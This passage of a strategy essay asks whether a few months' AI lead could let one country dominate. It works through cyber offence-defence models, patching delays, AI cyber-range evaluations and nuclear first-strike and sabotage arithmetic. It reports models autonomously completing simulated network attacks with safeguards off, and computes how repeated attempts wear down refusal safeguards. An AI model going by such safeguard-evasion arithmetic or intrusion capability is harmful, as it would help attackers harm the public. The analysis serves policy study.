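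That advantage would be smaller against B. Atahualpa had no adviser who could tell him what Cortés had done to the Aztec emperor. B's AI, which would be only months behind A's, could study the same history, recognise many of A's tactics and warn the countries A was trying to win over. A would have a greater advantage over governments with no capable AI on their side.

In Biddle's account, new technology widened the gap between skilled and unskilled armies without greatly changing the balance between skilled ones. AI could complicate this if it supplied skill as well as weapons, for example by checking whether tanks were properly hidden. If both sides had such help, the side with the better AI would find fewer mistakes to exploit, although it might still notice some that the other side's AI had missed.

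A would also have to work fast. Cortés took about two years to capture Tenochtitlán, and the Portuguese had more than two decades before their neighbours on land caught up. Kitchener needed over two years to reach Omdurman. None of these campaigns would fit into A's six-month lead, though A could still win if B's AI matched A's while B's army was still adapting to it.

### Why famous victories are a poor sample

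Nearly all famous conquests succeeded, so estimating how often a small technical edge is enough requires counting the failed attempts too. Three successes would be a 75% success rate if there were four attempts, but 5% if there were 60.

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his examples. He argues that three conquests within a few decades by people from the same small region are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he had not left out a larger one that the Spaniards failed to conquer. He says that he didn't know about Albuquerque when he began writing. He had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a similar case from the same period, and then found Albuquerque's.

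This is a better answer than most historical analogies get, but Kokotajlo was looking for another success, and the same period had many failures. Albuquerque failed at Aden, and the Chinese defeated a Portuguese fleet nine years later. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived to reach Mexico. In Chile, the Mapuche drove the Spaniards out of their southern towns around 1600 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

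Conclusions drawn from later wars also depend on which cases are chosen. Two years before Omdurman, an Ethiopian army of about 100,000, which had bought large numbers of modern rifles, destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000 at Adwa. An analyst who looked only at Omdurman would conclude that a European army could beat almost any number of Africans. Including Adwa would lead the analyst to ask how each side was armed. The Gulf War is even more unusual, and Biddle chose to study it because no earlier war had produced such low losses.

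Historians also rarely have a measure of technology that is independent of the result. The figures of 230 and 400 for Omdurman come from the death toll, so using them to explain the death toll would be circular. Range, rate of fire and armour thickness can be measured separately, but each gives a different ratio, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The victories therefore cannot show that a threefold advantage on A's measure is enough, because nobody knows what that advantage would correspond to in Mexico or Iraq.

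The losing side's capabilities also matter. In his 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo wrote that any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He noted that at least a few countries had always been near the technological frontier and had kept one another in check. B's country would also be near the frontier. It could copy A's weapons, supply them to A's other opponents and perhaps threaten A's cities with nuclear missiles. The Incas, the Khalifa and Saddam Hussein could do none of this against the countries that defeated them.

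## Cyber attack and defence when one side is months ahead

The campaigns of Cortés and Kitchener took years, but a cyber operation could easily be completed within developer A's six-month lead. Software can be deployed quickly, and one flaw that defenders haven't found in a popular program can expose every computer that runs it to attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects on cyber conflict. One reason is that AI systems could learn by attacking and defending simulated networks, without human examples.

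### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes how easy attacking is compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in a 1978 article. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis thought the balance had two parts: how much an investment in attack achieves against an investment in defence, and how much a side gains by moving first. He argued that when attacking is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to attack before a rival does.

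Analysts often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is three to one. A long-standing rule of thumb is that an attacker on land needs the same ratio to break through a defended line, and A's threefold lead would just meet it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio can change when both sides invest more. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half of its border. An attacker will go through the gap, so the wall achieves little. Doubling the wall's length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had doubled their resources, because its fortifications did not cover the Belgian border.

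### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Their model gives

expected zero days = a × (N − d) / N

where N is the number of flaws in the defender's systems, a is the number that the attacker finds and d is the number that the defender finds. Neither side can find more than N.

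If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero days, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, the maximum for equal effort. If each finds 90, the number falls to 9 again. Growing investment therefore favours the attacker until the defender has found about half of the flaws, and favours the defender after that.

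To illustrate a threefold lead, suppose A's country and B's country each have systems with 100 flaws, and A finds three times as many flaws as B in both countries' systems until it has found them all.

| Found by B | Found by A | A's zero days against B | B's zero days against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 27 | 7 |
| 20 | 60 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 | 90 | 63 | 3 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

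A's advantage in zero days grows from about 4:1 to 21:1, although A's AI is never more than three times as good as B's. The advantage then becomes total, because A has found every flaw in its own systems while B's systems still have open flaws. This is an exception to the sceptic's third premise, that a capped capability ratio caps the ratio of usable power. But the total advantage lasts only until B's AI is three times as good as it was when that advantage began. If capability doubles every four months, that takes 6.3 months, the same as A's time lead.

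The model leaves out a good deal. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so A might never find them all. A and B also use much of the same software, so a repair that protects one may protect the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but AI tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but in the long run they expect defenders to benefit if their tools can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

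### The patching race

In the model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice the defender still has to repair it, and the whole race has four steps:

1. The leader's AI finds a flaw.
2. Defenders learn of it, because their own AI finds it, someone reports it or they notice an attack.
3. The software's makers write and test a patch.
4. Everyone who uses the software installs the patch.

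The last step can be slow even for a serious flaw. The makers of Pillow, a popular image-handling library, released a patch for a critical flaw on 16 October 2026. Ten days later, Debian 12 and 13, two versions of a widely used operating system, still had no repaired package, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-112900 no Pillow* (2026). Many companies also run old versions of software that a new patch does not fit. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws and rewrote the patches for older versions. Customers remain exposed until they install these patches. Industrial equipment can be even harder to protect, since some of it cannot run modern security software.

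Suppose A's AI finds a software flaw today and B's AI will find the same flaw in six months. The repair time runs from when the software's makers learn of the flaw until B's last important system has the patch. This illustrative table shows how long B stays exposed.

| How the makers learn of the flaw | Repair takes two weeks | Repair takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| B's AI finds it after six months | 6.5 months | 30 months |
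| A uses it after one month and B notices at once | 1.5 months | 25 months |
| A reports it at once | 2 weeks | 24 months |

A's six-month lead matters more when repair is quick. If repair takes two weeks, A can extend B's exposure to six and a half months by keeping the flaw secret. But A loses most of that benefit as soon as B notices an attack, so A has a reason to save the flaws it has found for one large operation. If repair takes two years, B is exposed for at least that long whatever A does, and A's lead adds only a quarter to that time.

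Slow repair also endangers A. Suppose A reports the flaw and its country installs the patch at a steady pace over two years. When B's AI finds the flaw in month six, three-quarters of A's systems are still open, and the last will stay open for another 18 months. If repairs took two weeks, A's systems would have been safe five and a half months before B found the flaw. A lead is therefore most useful to a country that can repair its own systems quickly while its rival cannot.

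If A shares the patch, B can install it too, and A can then no longer use the flaw to attack B. A could protect some of its own systems without telling anyone, for example by disconnecting them, but it could hardly do this for a whole economy. A government with many vulnerable companies at home may therefore prefer to have the flaw repaired everywhere.

### Restricting access to the strongest models

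The race changes again if other people can use A's AI. Lohn describes three possibilities. Under controlled access, only one or a few organisations have the best models, because they are expensive or depend on a secret method or a new chip. Under limited control, a few companies sell access but cannot reliably stop misuse, because they have too many users or because their competitors have looser rules. In the third case, capable models spread so widely that nobody can restrict them.

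Controlled access would preserve most of A's lead. But Lohn points out that a government could lead in cyber operations without leading in AI, by giving ordinary models its own classified data and tools, and B's government might do this. A better model may also bring no benefit if a weaker one can already do the job. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

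The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 resembled limited control. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors users it considers high-risk, so it might stop such a person before they had made 20 attempts.

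Restrictions of this kind stop working once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

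The lag seems larger for the hardest work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. AISI had warned that the estimate of four to seven months did not show whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April.

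### Attacks on simulated networks

As part of that jump, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had.

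| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. Between July and September, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding. From September to November, they became almost three times as fast at the attack, but their success rate did not change. A lead of a few months can therefore decide whether a particular attack succeeds, but only if the target's defences can stop the weaker model and not the stronger one.

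Another test of the same models shows a more gradual change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

Zero Energy was also easier than a real attack in several respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

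- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No human or AI security team responded to the attack.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect.
- An important Windows security feature was off.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum because larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He added that the test did not show whether they could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reports that he expects open-weight models to gain similar abilities in 2027, four to 15 months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

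### What early access achieved for defenders

A company with the strongest model can give defenders a head start by letting them use it first. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access in early April 2026, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, as Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

Repair was much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 findings and listed only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in the previous two months but only 15 fixes. Anthropic calls human checking the bottleneck, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

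The ledger may make the programme look worse than it was. VulnCheck, a company that sells security products, separately counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Many of the unrepaired findings may also be unimportant. The developers of curl, a common data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports on their software, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws.

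Still, the timing is worrying. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and early November, when most of the flaws found were still unrepaired. Better AI sped up discovery far more than checking and repair. B could therefore receive a long list of its own flaws and still be unable to fix them before A attacked.

The ledger also provides evidence about Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption about unrelated discoveries. The number of findings it marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. Different searchers are evidently finding some of the same flaws, which helps defenders. But duplicates made up only 4.4% of all findings, and because Anthropic had published less than a fifth of them, nobody knows how large the overlap is.

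### Whether cyber superiority could be decisive alone

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. It classifies the weapon as a source of "subnuclear dominance" because the weapon could subdue a rival in many ways without removing its nuclear deterrent. Such an attack would therefore not meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

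B's defences also have advantages that better AI cannot easily remove. Lohn notes that defenders design the networks being attacked and can disconnect the most important systems. Even a superintelligent attacker could not copy data faster than a connection allows. It also could not directly break software that mathematicians have proved secure, although it could look for false assumptions in the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware works correctly. Disconnecting a system does not fully protect it, however. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack that used four zero days, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no direct internet connection. But Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching uranium.

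The effects of a cyberattack are also hard to predict, because A cannot rehearse on B's real networks and B may change them at any time. If A's plan needed ten attacks to work, and each had an independent 90% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time. A government might accept those odds for espionage but not for a war that it would lose if the plan failed. Lohn cites the small role of cyberattacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine as some evidence that they offer attackers less than people had believed. That evidence has limited value now, because the invasion began before AI models could carry out such attacks on their own.

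Damage may not last long either. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions a serious AI-powered hack that disabled some of a large British ministry's online services for days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to isolate and restore damaged systems while keeping essential services running. It also advises them to repair flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. Damage to physical equipment, such as large electrical transformers, could take much longer to repair.

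Meanwhile, B could retaliate with missiles, aircraft or an embargo, and with cyberattacks on anything A had not yet repaired. Tightly controlling access to A's model would delay B in obtaining an equally good one and give A more time to prepare, but it would not make the damage last longer or stop B from using other weapons. The strongest argument that a cyberattack could be decisive is therefore that A would use it to help its armed forces win before B recovered.

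In an earlier example, A's forces were only 1.1 times as strong as B's. Suppose a surprise cyberattack disables 80% of B's forces, and B restores half of its still-disabled forces each week. A's advantage would be 5.5 to 1 on the day of the attack but only about 1.16 to 1 four weeks later. In a contest with a decisiveness of 2, A's chance of winning would fall from 97% to 57%. To use its advantage before B recovers, A would need troops, ships and aircraft in position before the cyberattack, and B might notice them.

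## Nuclear deterrence and sabotage as limits on a leader

Developer A's government could win a conventional war within weeks and still lose its largest cities if B's government has nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Strategists call such weapons a second-strike force. Countries usually keep them on submarines, on trucks that move around the countryside, or in hardened underground silos.

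A nuclear force doesn't have to match the attacker's to deter an invasion. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Thousands of extra American warheads don't change that. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decided the outcome, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

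Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy described three ways to defeat a second-strike force in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires.

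### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose B's country has 100 nuclear targets, such as silos, trucks and submarines, and A's country has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is the single-target chance raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each target | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
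| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 96.7% | 3.3 | 3.4% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If failures fall in proportion to capability, A's threefold lead turns a failure rate of 10% into 3.3%. A would still expect three or four targets to survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying every target, it would need to cut its failure rate about a hundredfold, from 10% to about 0.1%. A threefold improvement helps more when the attacker is already very good. For example, cutting a failure rate from 1% to 0.33% would raise the chance of complete success from 37% to 72%. B could cancel either improvement by tripling its number of targets, because the expected number of survivors would then be unchanged.

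*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. If p is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself, the gain from disarming the rival must exceed

(I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Without I, the gain must be worth about 168 times the damage from retaliation if A can destroy each target with 95% probability. At 99% it must be worth 1.7 times the damage, and at 99.9% about a tenth, which is still enormous for a nuclear attack. The formula somewhat overstates the gain the attacker needs because it treats one surviving weapon as being as bad as 50, though one may be bad enough. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

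### How a threefold lead could do more than threefold damage

Nothing guarantees that failures fall only in proportion to capability. Against a silo, the standard formula for the chance that a warhead misses is

chance of a miss = ½^((R/c)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and c is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. If A's AI makes c three times smaller, the exponent becomes nine times larger, and a 10% chance of missing falls to one in a billion. Accuracy then hardly matters any more, and the remaining failures come from missiles that break down or silos that have already launched.

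Cheaper weapons would also let A fire more than one at each target. If each weapon has a 10% chance of failing and A fires three at every target, all three will fail at a given target only 0.1% of the time. A then has about a 90% chance of destroying all 100 targets. But this works only if the failures are independent, and they aren't when A hasn't found a submarine, because every shot at it will miss.

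Missile defence multiplies the effect again. Suppose each of B's 100 targets has a 10% chance of surviving the strike and launching one warhead, and A's interceptors miss 10% of the warheads launched. Each target then has a 1% chance of landing a warhead on A, so A has a 37% chance of escaping unharmed. If AI cuts both failure rates to a third, that chance rises to 89%. It would be far lower if a submarine with 200 warheads survived, because interceptors that miss 3.3% of warheads would still let six or seven through.

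A single failure that affects all of B's forces at once could hurt B even more. Suppose A has a 20% chance of disabling B's whole command network with a cyberattack, and if that fails, A's missiles still destroy each target with 95% probability. The chance that B can't retaliate rises from 0.6% to about 20%, even though A's missiles are no better. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* warns that armed forces are building AI more deeply into their nuclear command systems, which could create new weaknesses of this kind.

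Fearon replies that governments can separate these networks from the internet much more rigorously than they do now. He adds that a cyberattack would probably disable them only temporarily, so A would also have to destroy B's weapons or overthrow its government before the networks recovered. B could also prepare for the loss of its leaders. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, and think weaker states might want something similar. That would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely.

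A's missiles could also fail together. If they all rely on the same satellites or AI model, one mistake could spoil the entire attack.

### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects superintelligence to provide a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks and colleagues list possible ways to overcome those deterrents, including sensors that make the ocean "transparent", AI that finds every mobile launcher, and a missile shield.

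AI Frontiers published a more detailed plan by Govind Pimpale in June 2026. It would start with a large constellation of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers could find stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, while the radar satellites also looked for mobile launchers. Missiles on low, fast trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving B little time to launch its own before they hit. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles B still launched.

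Pimpale also draws on 2017 work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that missiles had become much more accurate since the Cold War. They argued that better sensors were also making hidden weapons easier to find. With very accurate missiles, an attacker could use much smaller warheads and cause little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that such an attack would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and thinks this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

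His plan depends on how much interceptors cost relative to missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, B can overwhelm any shield by building more missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a threefold reduction would leave it more than three times as expensive.

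Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production, and Pimpale gives a reason to expect some savings there. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, because its makers have to recover their engineering and testing costs from few sales.

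The plan would also take much longer than A's six-month lead. According to Pimpale, the United States will launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation in 2028. B's government would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit and could respond long before they were ready.

### Submarines, trucks and untested plans

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI can make a disarming strike reliable enough to attempt. Submarines, the hardest targets, can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and commercial shipping keeps making the oceans noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but B could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

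Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider mobile launchers easier to find. China shows many of its launchers in parades, and AI could learn from the pictures what to look for in satellite images. Winter-Levy thinks this could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. But B can have cheap countermeasures. B can hang nets over roads, build decoys, and move launchers at night or under cloud. It can also drive them faster. If a launcher can go in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of its speed, so driving 1.7 times as fast cancels a threefold improvement in A's ability to search.

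Before a strike, A's government could test its own missiles, but not whether it had found every hidden weapon or seen through every decoy. Even for the parts it could test, by a common statistical rule, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%. Lalwani asks whether a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. She and Winter-Levy think a strike that is 95% effective leaves the attacker in much the same position as before, because the surviving 5% of weapons can still destroy its cities.

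Timing is the weakest part of their argument, as they partly acknowledge. Winter-Levy says the outcome may depend on whether AI gives the attacker new abilities faster than the defender can adapt. Adapting can take a defender many years. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to its warheads typically take a decade. If AI made a submarine fleet easy to find within a year, its owner could not replace it in time.

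Some of A's progress might also be invisible to B. B can watch A launch satellites, but it may not notice that A has become much better at analysing the intelligence it already has. A six-month lead could then create a window of vulnerability, especially for mobile launchers. But B could close it with nets, decoys and faster trucks, which take weeks or months, rather than a new submarine fleet. B could start using them as a precaution without knowing what A had learned.

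Fearon mentions more drastic responses for a government that no longer trusted its missiles, such as hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggling them into the attacker's country in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defence. Such weapons could preserve deterrence even against excellent missile defences, but they would also make the world more dangerous.

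### Whether nuclear superiority helps in a crisis

A may benefit from being able to launch a strike even if it never does. If B's leaders believe a strike would destroy most of their weapons, they might give way in a dispute. Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig compared the two sides in nuclear crises since 1945 and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He argued that this side expected to suffer less in a nuclear war and could therefore accept a higher risk of one.

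Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a much larger set of coercive threats, including threats by countries without nuclear weapons, and found that nuclear powers were no better at forcing others to make concessions. They argue that nuclear weapons are useful for defending what a country already has but poor for taking something new, because few people believe that a government would start a nuclear war for a limited gain. Kroenig asked who won once a nuclear crisis had begun, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether threats worked in general. There have also been few nuclear crises, and the country with more warheads often had stronger conventional forces as well, so it is hard to tell which advantage decided the outcome.

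Both could be partly right. Suppose a nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to either side, and A values a concession at 1 unit. A should then accept at most a 1% risk of war for it. If AI reduces the damage A would suffer to a third, A can accept a 3% risk. B may accept only 1% over a fishing dispute, so A would prevail. But if B's survival is at stake and B values that at 50 units, B will accept a 50% risk, and A's increase from 1% to 3% makes no difference.

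This fits what Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves". He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters Russia cares enough about. With a threefold lead, A might therefore win a series of smaller disputes. But the lead would not let A dictate to a nuclear rival on questions of survival, as Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires. Small concessions could still weaken B over time, particularly if B gave up chips, bases or allies it would need later.

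### Sabotage before the lead matures

B can act before A's AI threatens its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to bring one country dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. B has a reason to act because A can threaten B's survival if it controls a superintelligent system, and the system may threaten everyone if A loses control of it. B could secretly degrade A's training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or bomb them. Since A knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter it from seeking a monopoly on power.

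Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. As a precedent, they mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own estimate for each, with the United States as the leader:

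- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If that happens, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. On these numbers, which are personal judgements, sabotage could be a serious possibility but not something to rely on. The six-month threshold equals A's time lead, so an attack that delayed A by six months would bring B level with A, unless A retaliated by delaying B for just as long.

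### What could go wrong with deterrence by sabotage

A nuclear attack is obvious, but the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable is not. A could add a few more chips every month and never give B a clear reason to act. Delaney replies that threats can work without a precise limit. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. B could also begin with small cyberattacks to warn A that it was getting close to the limit.

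B would also have to know what A was doing. B can count missiles by satellite, but it can't measure a model's capability that way, and A may keep its best model for internal use. Suppose B's intelligence service raises the alarm for 90% of real bids for dominance and for 10% of harmless projects. If one in 20 large projects is a real bid, about two-thirds of the alarms are false. B could raise its standard of evidence, but it would then miss more real bids or notice them later.

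Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks A could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence before B attacked. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side constantly looks for signs that it must strike. He considers the comparison with the Cold War misleading, since mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first.

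Less violent sabotage avoids some of these problems but may achieve too little. A could repair a damaged data centre, spread its training over many sites or move it underground. Delaney thinks these measures would be slow and expensive, which might let B catch up. B could also claim to have hidden malicious code in A's models. Even if the claim were false, it could make A's armed forces hesitate to rely on them.

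Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. They also think many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they consider an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

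### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use these risks to argue against racing at all. The case for an American race to superintelligence rests on the assumptions that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands this, it has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished. The race then brings about the war that its supporters hope to avoid or win easily. Katzke and Futerman call this the Manhattan Trap, after the Manhattan Project.

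They allow that China might not attack if it did not realise what was at stake, if the United States kept its project secret, or if China believed it could win the race itself. The first exception contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity is unlikely to stay secret. A close race would give China less reason to attack, but it would also leave an American victory far from certain.

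Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually assume. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of a prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman think that racing alone is much less attractive, because it invites an attack and because the developer may lose control of its AI. If racing alone is worth 1 point instead of 4, a country does better by holding back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. They conclude that the two countries mainly need a way to check on each other.

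Katzke and Futerman address their argument to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive, and do not try to prove that it will be. They think other countries could probably keep up if AI improved military strength only gradually. A reader who is confident that A's lead has a low cap can therefore reject the argument, but then loses the main reason for racing.

### Whether a cap makes sabotage less likely

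Delaney stresses that the gap between two countries matters more than which one first crosses some threshold. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its power and has little reason to risk a war. Likewise, if B expects to reach A's present level in six months whatever happens, it does not need to attack.

But B would have to know that the cap existed. Some estimates of how easily AI can replace computing power imply a hard ceiling on research, while others imply none, and B's generals are unlikely to stake their country's survival on the estimates that imply a ceiling. Even a real cap of three on research might allow a much larger gap in technology. B might also worry about what A could buy with its extra income over the next ten years. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use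 force in a crisis.

A cap would probably change the timing and type of sabotage more than it would remove the motive. If A's AI could leave B's far behind in a few months, B would have to decide quickly whether to attack. With a capped lead, B could wait, improve its defences and see whether the gap was growing. Large attacks would be harder to justify because no single month would make much difference. Theft and quiet cyberattacks would remain attractive because they take fewer resources and can shorten a six-month lead considerably.

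Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't compete in AI itself. A cap on A's lead over B would not reassure a third country that has nuclear weapons but hardly any advanced chips.

### Proposals for showing restraint

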